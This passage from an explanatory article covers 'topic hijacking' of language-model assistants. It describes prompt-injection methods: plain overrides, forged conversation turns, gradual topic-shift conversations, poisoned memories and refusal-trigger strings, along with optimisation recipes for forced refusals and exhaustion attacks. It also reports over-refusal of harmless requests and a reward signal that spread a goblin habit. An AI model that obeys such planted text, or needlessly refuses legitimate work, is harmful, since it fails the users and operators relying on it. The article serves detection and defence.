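# Topic hijacking of language-model assistants and how to detect it

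## What a topic hijack is

A topic hijack is an attack that makes an AI assistant talk about something unrelated, whatever its user asks. For example, an attacker might make the assistant on a bank's website answer a question about overdraft fees with a paragraph on the history of lighthouses, and a request to block a stolen card with an explanation of how a lighthouse lens bends light. The servers would still be running, and the replies would be quick and factually correct, but no customer could get help with banking.

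For customers, a topic hijack is a denial of service because the assistant becomes useless to them, even though no machine has failed. Staff who watch only for crashes and slow responses would see nothing wrong. The name "topic hijacking" is not yet settled. Researchers have mostly studied closely related attacks, under several names and with several measures of success, so readers have to check what each study counted as a successful attack.

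### What the model reads before it answers

Assistants of this kind run on large language models, programs that write by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. The customer's one-line message is only part of the model's input. The whole input is called the context, which Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The bank's might fill a page about tone, products and what to leave to human staff. The user's message is u, and d is data from elsewhere, such as web pages, documents, saved memories and the output of software tools.

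Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them. For the overdraft question, the bank's software might search its help pages, pick a few passages that resemble the question, and join them to the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new message in one sequence. If the customer has attached a screenshot, the system converts it into vectors of numbers, the form in which the model also handles words, and adds those to the sequence. The model then continues the sequence token by token.

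Vendors intend some of this text to carry more authority than the rest. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a ranking from vendors' documents, in which a developer's instructions have high authority, a user's message has medium authority, and retrieved documents, web pages and uploaded files have none. Training teaches models to follow such a ranking but does not guarantee that they will. Chat templates, the markers that show where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins, are not a reliable safeguard either. According to Chen and Yao (2024), in *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection*, a model cannot verify that the marked speaker wrote the words. They exploited this by adding a forged reply after a user's request, and then a new request, so that the original request looked already answered. The method succeeded 92% of the time on average against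 GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on a test set from which they had removed harmful instructions.

The general name for such attacks is prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in the model's context so that the model follows them instead of its user or developer. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect when it arrives in a web page, document or other outside data. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent this properly because a database can accept the form's contents through a channel that it never executes. A language model has no equivalent channel because it predicts each token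 from everything before it. He concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should plan to limit the damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly recommends delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering, but does not count them as a hard boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the point mathematically. Suppose a detector sees one of the model's internal vectors and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

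P_e = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of vector lie: 0 if their distributions coincide, 1 if they do not overlap at all. At the input, the word "the" gets the same vector whether the bank or a stranger wrote it. So the distributions overlap, TV is below 1, and some error is unavoidable.

The paper's result rules out a perfect guarantee for models that process all text in one shared pipeline, but it doesn't show how often a particular assistant will go wrong. An error rate above zero may still be tiny. Deeper in the network, where a vector also reflects its position and surroundings, the paper assumes the overlap instead of deriving it. Its main theorem concerns decisions such as refusals and tool permissions, and doesn't directly address what a model's ordinary prose is about.

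### Three conditions

An assistant has suffered a topic hijack if all of the following hold:

1. Its output is off-task, meaning that it does not address the user's request.
2. This happens across requests that have nothing to do with one another.
3. Someone intended it.

A little notation makes the breadth condition clearer. Let x be the user's request, c the rest of the context and y the answer, so that the model produces y with probability P(y | x, c). In a working assistant this distribution changes a great deal with x: a question about fees and a question about stolen cards have different good answers. In a hijack the attacker turns c into some c*, and for nearly every x

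P(y | x, c*) ≈ Q(y),

where Q is a distribution in which the request plays no part. An attacker who tampers with the model itself changes P and leaves c alone, with the same result. To picture the difference, shuffle a day's answers and ask a stranger to match them to the questions. With a healthy assistant the stranger would get most pairs right. With the lighthouse assistant the stranger would do little better than chance.

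The definition needs the word "nearly" because a hijacked model may still adapt its subject to the question, for example by telling the mortgage customer about lighthouse keepers' mortgages. It also needs to specify the range of x. An instruction planted in one help page affects only questions for which the assistant retrieves that page, while a poisoned memory affects one customer and an altered system prompt affects everybody. A report that an assistant is hijacked is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the affected users and requests.

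An answer that doesn't depend on the request isn't necessarily a hijack either. A notice that the service is closed for maintenance is the same for every question, but it is no hijack if the bank put it there. The formula also can't establish intent, because accidents produce the same pattern. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies models that stray because their input contains innocent text that looks like an instruction, such as a leftover to-do note, a formatting hint, or a trace from some other system. The customer sees the same useless answer in either case, but the difference matters to the operator, who can delete a stray note, while an attacker may come back by another route. In practice, the first two conditions can be observed, but the third usually can't be settled until someone has found the cause.

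### Forms of off-task output

The lighthouse case is a full replacement, in which the assistant writes fluent text on another subject instead of answering. This is the central case of topic hijacking, and filters that look for dangerous content have trouble catching it because text about lighthouses is harmless.

In a milder form, the attacker adds an unrelated subject to a real answer. The customer learns the overdraft fee and then reads two sentences about lighthouses. Because the answer still contains the fee, it is not strictly off-task and is better called a partial hijack. It becomes a full hijack when the added material displaces the answer. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), allows for both forms when it describes hijacked agents (assistants that carry out tasks) as performing the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's. *TopicAttack* (2025) gives an example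 in which the user's topic is Jacksonville and the injected instruction asks for a Starbucks advertisement. Such an abrupt change often fails, so the attack fabricates a stretch of conversation that moves gradually from one subject to the other.

The remaining form is gibberish, which is strings of characters or words that convey nothing. People notice it at once, so it suits an attacker who only wants to make the service useless better than one with a message to spread. Some output is gibberish only to software. NIST describes an injection that makes a model replace letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets. A person can still read the result, but the next program in the chain may fail on it.

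### Where the idea comes from

In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) credits the security firm Preamble with discovering prompt injection, which the firm reported privately to OpenAI in May 2022. Riley Goodside drew public attention to it later that year, and Simon Willison named it.

The idea of making a model output content chosen by an attacker goes back to November 2022, when *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) introduced "goal hijacking". Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, put a short handwritten override where the user's text would go, and counted how often the model printed a target phrase instead of doing its task. Against text-davinci-002, the most vulnerable of the five GPT-3 models they tested, the attack worked 58.6% of the time with a hateful phrase and 70% of the time with a harmless one. Those models are long out of use, and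 the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The higher rate for harmless content is still relevant because a topic hijack doesn't need offensive content.

Goal hijacking is still broader than topic hijacking, because it includes attacks whose text derails one request but might not derail the next. Later work described something closer to topic hijacking. Chen and Yao define goal hijacking as forcing specific outputs regardless of what the user asked, although one of their variants needs a forged reply tailored to each question. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024) uses "universal" for goal hijacking that does not depend on the request, and notes that few researchers had examined it at the time.

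The concern with usefulness comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, who introduced indirect prompt injection and listed attacks on availability among its threats. Such an attack might make a model completely unusable, or block a single capability such as search. They tried five on Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in the code of a web page that the assistant read from the browser's sidebar:

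- A loop of background work, after which the assistant often timed out without answering.
- An order to begin every sentence with a special marker that Bing Chat could not reproduce, which often left search links with no text.
- An order not to use search, which often worked though not consistently, and a variant that asked for less helpful content.
- Corruption of the search query with lookalike characters, so that the results were useless.
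- Invisible characters inserted into the search results, which wasted time and could lead the model to make up a summary.

These were demonstrations without success rates, and none of them replaced the answer with a subject the attacker chose. They showed that a stranger with no access to the assistant could make it useless to someone else. Greshake and colleagues also found that an injection, once read, in most cases kept affecting the assistant for the rest of the conversation, so one planted text can spoil many unrelated requests.

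The lighthouse assistant belongs to both lines of work, but standard classifications tend to split it between two categories. NIST puts the failure to give helpful output under availability, and attacker-specified answers under integrity, its category for corrupted output. The term "denial of service" is more confusing, because many researchers use it for attacks that exhaust a system's resources. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) measures attacks that keep a model writing long after it should have stopped, and *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers attacks that waste computation but may leave the answer correct. In a topic hijack, the system keeps running normally but its answers are useless.

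Related terms are also used inconsistently. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives "prompt divergence" as a synonym for goal hijacking. In *JAILGUARD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count as a "hijacking attack" a case where an attacker gets a spam filter to pass a lottery scam, although the filter is still doing its assigned task and only gets the answer wrong. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, observe that writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of attack categories.

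### Who would want one

Some people manipulate chatbots for fun. Securelist's *What is prompt injection?* describes users who persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to sell them a vehicle for a dollar, a deal the dealership declined to honour. A prank typed into a chat window usually disrupts only that chat, so it falls short of a topic hijack, for which the prankster would have to get text in front of other people's assistants.

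A commercial rival has more to gain. Damianakis and Psounis mention a support bot that an attacker forces to recommend a competitor, and a bot that recommends nobody and talks about lighthouses might help the competitor nearly as much. Campaigners and governments care which subjects the assistant raises or avoids. Greshake and colleagues warn of propaganda and political censorship, and they got Bing Chat to disparage and avoid *The New York Times*. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. Advertisers have an obvious use for the partial form. A website's owner might also plant derailing text to repel scrapers, the programs that copy pages in bulk. The owner would regard this as defence, but it still meets the definition if it sends an ordinary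 reader's assistant off topic.

It is hard to say how common each motive is, because much of the record, including Rehberger's catalogue of exploits, consists of researchers' own demonstrations. The effort required is unlikely to deter anyone, since Greshake and colleagues report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

### Where an attack can enter

An attacker can hijack an assistant through any part of its context or through the model itself. They can type into the conversation, or trick a user into pasting text copied from a hostile site. They can also place instructions in a web page, an email, a tool's output or a document in a RAG store. One scan cited by Damianakis and Psounis found over 12,000 such instructions in web pages. An assistant's saved memories can hold instructions too. *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a post on Rehberger's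 blog Embrace The Red, shows a website planting a memory that disables ChatGPT for a user across later chats, until the user deletes it. Images can carry written instructions, and a search algorithm can build strings or images that steer a model without containing any instruction a person would recognise. Someone with inside access can edit the system prompt or alter the model's internals. Data poisoning, which plants examples in training data, can install the behaviour before the assistant is deployed. Third-party software is another possible route. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) note in *When AI Meets the Web* that customer-service chatbots often rely on third-party plugins, and that their exposure to prompt injection remains poorly understood.

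## Telling a topic hijack from a refusal, a jailbreak and an ordinary fault

Someone who investigates a strange answer usually starts with one transcript and no known cause. Five questions sort most cases, and their order matters.

1. Did the model decline? An apology counts, and so does a blank reply or a task that stops halfway. The investigator should check the status code that comes with the reply as well as its wording, because some refusals carry no message. If the request was harmless, this is a needless refusal, and the next step is to find what set it off.
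2. Did it produce forbidden content? If the user asked for something that the developer had trained the model to withhold, and got it, this is a jailbreak. If a customer asked about overdraft fees and received a page of abuse, the answer is harmful but also off-task, so the remaining questions still apply.
3. Did it address the request? This takes the whole conversation, since an answer on a surprising subject may be what the user wanted. An answer that rambles on without end fails here, and its length gives it away. A real answer with a stray subject attached passes, but it could be a partial hijack and deserves the next two questions as well.
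4. Does the fault recur on unrelated requests? Ten or so everyday questions, each in a new conversation, are enough for a first look. It is best to send them from the affected account and then from a fresh one, because a poisoned memory follows one customer while an altered system prompt affects everybody.
5. Did anyone cause it? Until someone finds the planted text, the edited file or the innocent bug, the right label is "suspected topic hijack".

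The check for refusals comes first because a refusal, like a topic hijack, fails to address the request. An investigator who began with the third question would misclassify refusals as off-task output.

The fourth question rules out many false alarms. In July 2026, users of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found a text that reliably broke it, even with its memory switched off. A divider made of spaced hyphens had a similar effect. Replies opened mid-clause with a bare colon, as if the model were finishing somebody else's sentence. One user guessed that the model was treating the user's turn as unfinished. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) looked into the problem and judged this guess close, though the actual cause was more specific. The fault was reproducible and looked sinister, but it came with particular formatting, so ordinary questions without that formatting should get ordinary answers.

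The table gives the possible outcomes. A harm filter, here, is a classifier that looks for dangerous content.

| Case | Output | Who is harmed | Which filter sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Refusals that cluster around certain words or subjects | Users with innocent requests on those subjects | The harm filter, wrongly, if there is a separate one |
| Forced refusal | Refusals of harmless requests of every kind | Every user whose context or model the attacker reached | The harm filter, wrongly, or none if the model itself declines; a count of refusals shows the rise |
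| Jailbreak | Content the model should withhold, usually at the user's request | Whoever the content is used against | The harm filter, when it works |
| Exhaustion attack | Text or reasoning that goes on and on | Other users, who wait, and the operator, who pays | Limits on length and time |
| Out-of-scope use | A good answer to a request outside the assistant's job | The operator | A topic classifier |
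| Topic hijack | Usually harmless text that does not address the request | The users | A check that compares the answer with the request; the harm filter usually passes it |
| Innocent fixation | Real answers with a recurring stray subject | Users, mildly | Word counts over time |
| Isolated fault | One odd answer, or one odd answer per odd input | One user | Usually none |

### Why a harm filter passes a hijack

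A harm filter sorts text into safe and unsafe. Llama Guard is a series of separate language models built only for this task. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with several such classifiers, which detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the mass copying of a model's answers to train a rival. An off-topic paragraph about lighthouses falls into none of these categories, so these classifiers aren't designed to catch it.

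Such a filter can make two kinds of error. It can pass something unsafe (a false negative), which a jailbreak exploits, or block something safe (a false positive), which many forced refusals exploit. A topic hijack with harmless content exploits neither. The filter correctly labels the lighthouse paragraph safe, so making the filter more accurate would not help. The problem is how the answer relates to the request, which a harmfulness score doesn't measure.

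Anthropic's classifiers also look for jailbreak attempts, so a filter that reads the input might flag a crudely worded injection before the model answers. But the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because most sessions don't trigger one. At launch, classifiers redirected no requests in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Most needless refusals don't involve an attacker. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model with strong safety training may refuse because the request shares words with a request to kill something. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that when developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, it learns to associate linguistic cues in those requests with refusing.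 Some of those cues are harmless, so the model also refuses harmless requests that contain them.

Vendors sometimes knowingly block legitimate queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would hurt many legitimate users, because otherwise it would have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. The press soon reported complaints, as in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology interventions. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

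When a classifier fires on Fable 5, the user gets a reply from a less capable Claude model instead of an apology. Anthropic says it tells users when this happens, but an operator who looks only at the text might notice a sudden drop in quality and suspect tampering.

A forced refusal produces the same apologies by design. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, set out the attack on harm filters. Let f(m) = 1 mean that the filter judges a request unsafe. The request joins the user's own words m_u to a template m_t in the user's software, and the attacker replaces the template with an altered one, g(m_t). The aim is that for every safe m_u,

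f(m_u ⊕ m_t) = 0 but f(m_u ⊕ g(m_t)) = 1,

where ⊕ means joining the texts. The phrase "for every safe m_u" makes forced refusal a close relative of topic hijacking. In both, the output no longer depends on what the user asked, except that here it is always an apology. They are still worth separating, because a forced refusal often leaves a trail in the filter's log and a hijack usually leaves none.

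To build the alteration, the attacker starts from an openly harmful text that the filter already flags. A program then swaps and deletes tokens, and favours versions with a low value of

(1/|M|) Σ CE(f(m ⊕ a), "unsafe") + w₁ · length(a)² + w₂ · similarity(a, a₀).

The first term is small when the added text a makes the filter flag the safe requests m in a test set M as unsafe. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The other terms, with weights w₁ and w₂, are small when a is short and no longer resembles the harmful original a₀. The result is a short string that a person might mistake for a typing error.

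Attackers with full access to the filter's parameters could block over 97% of harmless requests on Llama Guard 3 by adding about 30 characters. Each generation of Llama Guard was more vulnerable than the last. The attack worked best on short requests, such as those customers type into a support window, and less well when the characters were inserted at a random place in the text. Without access to the parameters, it succeeded on up to 87% of requests against Llama Guard 3, 53% against GPT-3.5 and under 16% against GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning protected GPT-4o, but they did not test that explanation.

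Refusals can also be trained into a model directly. Training on ten examples of a safe question followed by an apology made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of safe requests. With twenty examples and a polite, ordinary-looking sentence as the trigger, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of them and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

Two existing defences made the attack on the filters less successful, but the filters then caught under 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of safe ones. The paper's more practical advice is to inspect the whole path from user to model by hand whenever many requests start to fail.

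These percentages describe models from 2024, and the prompt attacks assume an attacker who can edit files on the user's machine or mislead the user into installing a bad template. Later attacks require less of the attacker. Anthropic had published a test string that made Claude stop with a refusal, so that developers could check how their software handled one. Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that anybody could plant the string in a web page, a support ticket or a shared chat. Claude would then stop with the status "refusal" and no message. If the software replayed the conversation history, every later turn would also fail until somebody removed the string. Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May 2026. Promptfoo's *TabooRAG Transferable Blocking* (2026) records that attackers can also make an assistant refuse harmless questions by planting a single document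 that contains no explicit instruction.

*The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes such an attack from the target's side. Someone had left the string on a Wikipedia talk page that an automated agent fetched on a schedule, and each fetch ended the agent's session. The failure looked like a timeout or a bug, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The account is weak evidence because the affected AI agent wrote it, but the symptom agrees with Frichette's description. This symptom is the reason for checking the status code at the first question.

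The newest variant uses plausible safety warnings instead of strange strings or hidden commands. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated a household robot whose model reads a transcript of nearby speech. They added short warnings to the transcript, as an attacker might by playing them through a hidden loudspeaker. On its own, the most effective phrase stopped the robot in about a third of trials, averaged over four models and seven defensive prompts. The highest success rate, in longer conversations, was 98.3%. Two different warnings worked at least twice as well as one warning repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence of danger.

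Every defence that reduced the attack also made the robot less responsive to real hazards. Under some defences, the robot no longer halted, but it kept acknowledging the warning or raised false alarms instead of getting on with its task. Steinberg and Gal therefore counted any action that failed to advance the task. By that measure, one model, Qwen, failed to advance the task in between 9.8% and 59.8% of trials without an attack, depending on the defensive prompt. Likewise, an operator needs to know how often the assistant normally refuses before calling a rise in refusals an attack.

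Comparing the refused requests is a practical way to tell over-refusal from forced refusal. Over-refused requests have something in common, such as a word like "kill" or a subject like virology, and the assistant often answers them when they are rephrased. If it gives the same apology to questions about opening hours, mortgage rates and lost cards, the cause is probably something other than the requests themselves.

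### Answers that never end

An exhaustion attack makes a model produce far more text than needed. A language model does a full round of computation for each token, so the total computation grows roughly in line with the answer's length, and a few very long answers can occupy machines that many users share.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, did this with altered images. A model ends its answer by producing a special end token, and they found that this is much likelier after some kinds of word than others. Punctuation often precedes the end, while adjectives rarely do. Their method adjusts an image's pixels to lower

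L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(end),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer, pᵢ(end) is the probability of stopping at step i, and the weight wᵢ is larger after the kinds of word that usually come before a stop. A second term shrinks the model's internal vectors, which pushes the text into repetition. The models they attacked regularly ran to their output limit. With the limit relaxed, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, produced up to 367 times as many tokens as it did for a clean image. To craft the images, the attacker needs the model's parameters.

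The attack in *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires only the ability to send prompts and see how long the answers are. A program keeps a short list of numbers, expands it into the vectors that stand for words, and finds the nearest real tokens. It submits these as a prompt, measures the length of the answer, and adjusts the numbers to make the next answer longer. It found prompts that lengthened answers from commercial services in the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families. To measure the damage, the researchers sent five of these requests a minute to a private server with 16 AI chips. Responses took up to 100 times longer, and throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal.

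An exhaustion attack such as LingoLoop looks most like a topic hijack to the person who submitted the image, who gets pages of off-task repetition. The main victims are other users, who asked sensible questions and wait a long time for answers that are still correct. Operators can see an exhaustion attack in response times, chip load and output lengths, which stay normal during a topic hijack. A cap on output length limits the damage from endless text but does nothing against a hijack.

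### Users who want something else

A shop's website assistant that writes Python code for a visitor who asks for it doesn't meet the definition of a topic hijack, though people often call this hijacking. The answer depends on the request as closely as it should, and the next customer, who asks about a refund, gets help with a refund. The shop still has a fair complaint, since it pays for the computation and never meant to run a free programming service.

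It happens easily. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models keep to an assigned job. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, among them a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting injections, and a polite reply for anything out of scope. The test questions came in three sets:

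- 50 questions for each assistant that it should answer, which three people checked.
- 3,351 factual questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, that it should refuse.
- The same 3,351 questions in disguise, which another model had rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job.

In one example, the disguise turned a school exercise on fractions into a request to classify a Ms Johnson's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit. The researchers ran every item in English, Chinese and Hindi, for a total of over 220,000 items per model.

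The overall score is the harmonic mean of A, the share of proper questions that the model accepts, and R, the average of its refusal rates on the plain and the disguised sets:

S = 2AR / (A + R).

The harmonic mean punishes imbalance. Llama-3.3 (70B) accepted 99.62% of proper questions but refused only 69.73% of plain intruders and 4.21% of disguised ones. So R is 36.97, and S comes to 53.93, although the model almost never turned away a legitimate customer. These are some of the English results, in per cent:

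| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain intruders refused | Disguised intruders refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
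| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |

Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones here, and two models in this group already scored above 97. The weakness was worst in small and open-weight models, which are also the cheap ones a shop might choose. Letting a model reason before it answered lowered scores on average, though not always. Among the Qwen-3 models, it lowered the 32B version's score from 71.61 to 34.17 but raised the 30B version's from 65.10 to 88.64.

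After Llama-3.3, acting as a personnel assistant, accepted a single disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate on undisguised ones fell from 99.60% to 52.99%.

As a remedy, Lei and colleagues added a line after the user's message telling the model to forget the text above and return to its system prompt. The wording closely resembles that of an injection. The line raised Llama-3.3's score from about 54 to 95, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite worse, which then accepted only 56.57% of the questions it was there to answer. A shop that pushes its assistant too hard to reject Python requests will also cause it to refuse legitimate questions.

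OffTopicEval treats it as a serious failure when an assistant answers a forbidden but harmless question. It argues that the assistant has lost control, which may be a sign that its other safeguards would fail as well. That is a reasonable worry about how reliably the assistant obeys its system prompt, but it doesn't show that a stranger could spoil other people's conversations, which the paper does not test.

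### The goblins

In the most instructive innocent case, a subject did spread into unrelated conversations. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the case in detail.

In November 2025, OpenAI looked into ChatGPT's verbal tics after users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar. No test score had fallen and no alarm had gone off. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI found a pattern.

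ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as a response in the other settings. If ChatGPT had picked up a trend from the internet at large, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across the settings.

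The playful prompt explained only part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers to the same task that mentioned the creatures with answers that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it gave higher scores to the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

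The model also mentioned goblins when nobody had chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked these mentions through training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy answers, the only ones the reward applied to. Developers also reuse a model's own answers as training examples, so a tic that earns a reward can end up in later training data. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

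OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a standing instruction not to talk about such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

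The goblins pass the fourth question of the procedure, since they turned up in unrelated conversations, but they fail the other two conditions for a topic hijack because the answers still addressed the request and nobody intended the result. From a single transcript, an outsider could hardly have told them from a partial hijack by a mischievous insider. OpenAI settled the matter by comparing settings and then stages of training, which required records that an ordinary customer of a model vendor doesn't have. Such a customer can still count words by setting and by model version. A rise in a word's use that begins with a vendor's update and affects every account suggests that the vendor caused it.

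### Three invented transcripts

In the first case, a bank customer asks when the local branch opens, and the assistant apologises and says it can't help. Within the hour, two other customers ask about a mortgage rate and a lost card and get the same apology. The first diagnostic question is enough to detect this, because the model declined. The three requests share no word that a filter might wrongly flag as dangerous, so ordinary over-refusal is unlikely. This is a suspected forced refusal, but a filter misconfigured that morning would produce the same transcript. The quickest thing to check is the record of recent changes.

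The second transcript shows out-of-scope use. A customer tells the bank's assistant that the queue is long and her son is bored, and asks for a bedtime story with a lighthouse in it. The assistant replies with four paragraphs about a lighthouse keeper and his cat. A supervisor who has seen only the reply reports a hijack, but the story answers the customer's request. It is also harmless, and the assistant did not decline. The bank may want a stricter system prompt, but it has no attacker to look for.

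In the third case, a customer asks how to cancel a standing order and gets an answer about the oil used in nineteenth-century lighthouses. He rephrases the question and gets one about lighthouse keepers' pensions. The model has not refused or produced anything forbidden, but it has not addressed his request either. Staff send ten ordinary questions from a fresh account and get ten good answers, but from the customer's account they get lighthouses every time. Because the suspected topic hijack affects only one person, they first check what the assistant has stored about him. They find a note telling it to discuss only lighthouses, saved on a day when he had asked it to summarise a web page. This is a topic hijack if the page contained the instruction, but not if he typed it himself and forgot, because then the assistant has been doing what he asked.

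## Checking for instructions hidden in the text an assistant reads

The bank customer whose assistant would talk only about lighthouses had once asked it to summarise a web page. If that page caused the problem, someone should be able to find the sentence that did it. Planted instructions are usually readable prose and take no technical skill to write, unlike the scrambled strings that a search program produces. They use different methods to get a model to drop its task, and the crudest are the easiest to spot and the least likely to work on a recent model.

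### Overrides, faked conversations and gradual changes of subject

In a plain override, the attacker tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and gives it a new task. The model then has two conflicting sets of instructions, and its training determines which it follows. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) hijacked models this way. Used alone, the method works poorly on at least some newer models. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a standard hijacking test in which 253 of 256 attempts failed against gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

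A faked conversation avoids the contradiction, because a forged reply makes the old task look finished before the new one arrives. Chen and Yao, whose 92% success rate against GPT-4o came from this method, tried three versions of the forged reply:

- a reply that fits the user's actual question;
- an all-purpose reply that declines to answer and offers help with something else;
- the all-purpose reply with ordinary role names instead of the chat template's special markers, for use where software filters the markers out.

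For comparison they kept the plain overrides that came with their test prompts. They sent 200 prompts to each platform through its public website, five times over, at a rate of about one request every ten minutes. These are the average success rates in per cent:

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain override | 78.7 | 77.5 | 69.3 |
| Fitted reply | 92.0 | 90.6 | 84.5 |
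| All-purpose reply | 89.3 | 88.0 | 78.2 |
| All-purpose reply without template markers | 85.3 | 83.8 | 76.5 |

An attack counted as a success if the model printed the attacker's sentence, with or without a supporting explanation, or paraphrased it. Most successes were exact copies. Copying one sentence is easier than talking at length about another subject, so the table is only indirect evidence about topic hijacks. The lower rows are also more relevant than the 92%, because someone who plants text in a web page can't know what its readers will ask and so can't write a reply to fit the question.

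Some failed injections are useful to an investigator. In one, the user had asked for a translation into Russian, and the model translated the attacker's sentence instead of repeating it. In another, the model printed the attacker's claim that numbers are relative and then gave the correct answer to the user's sum. In both cases, the original request was still in the context and affected the answer. A reply that seems to mix two tasks may therefore be a sign of a partly successful injection.

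*TopicAttack* extends the faked conversation. Here the attacker knows the page but not the question, and assumes that the question will concern the page's subject. GPT-4o writes five exchanges between an imaginary user and assistant, which start near that subject and end near the attacker's. The poisoned page is then

T = T_b ⊕ T_t ⊕ I,

where ⊕ again joins texts, T_b is the honest text, T_t the invented conversation and I the attacker's instruction. A closing reminder tells the model to treat everything after it as data. The reminder is there to defeat the "sandwich" defence, in which the developer repeats the user's request after the document.

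The researchers took 900 questions from each of two reading-comprehension sets and planted instructions to advertise, spread propaganda or pass on phishing links in the accompanying documents. The table gives success rates in per cent for GPT-4.1, OpenAI's leading general model of early 2025, on one of the sets. "Marked data" means that the developer marked the start and end of the document with special symbols.

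| Method | No defence | Sandwich | Marked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 28.56 | 9.89 | 10.11 |
| Plain override | 40.22 | 5.56 | 2.89 |
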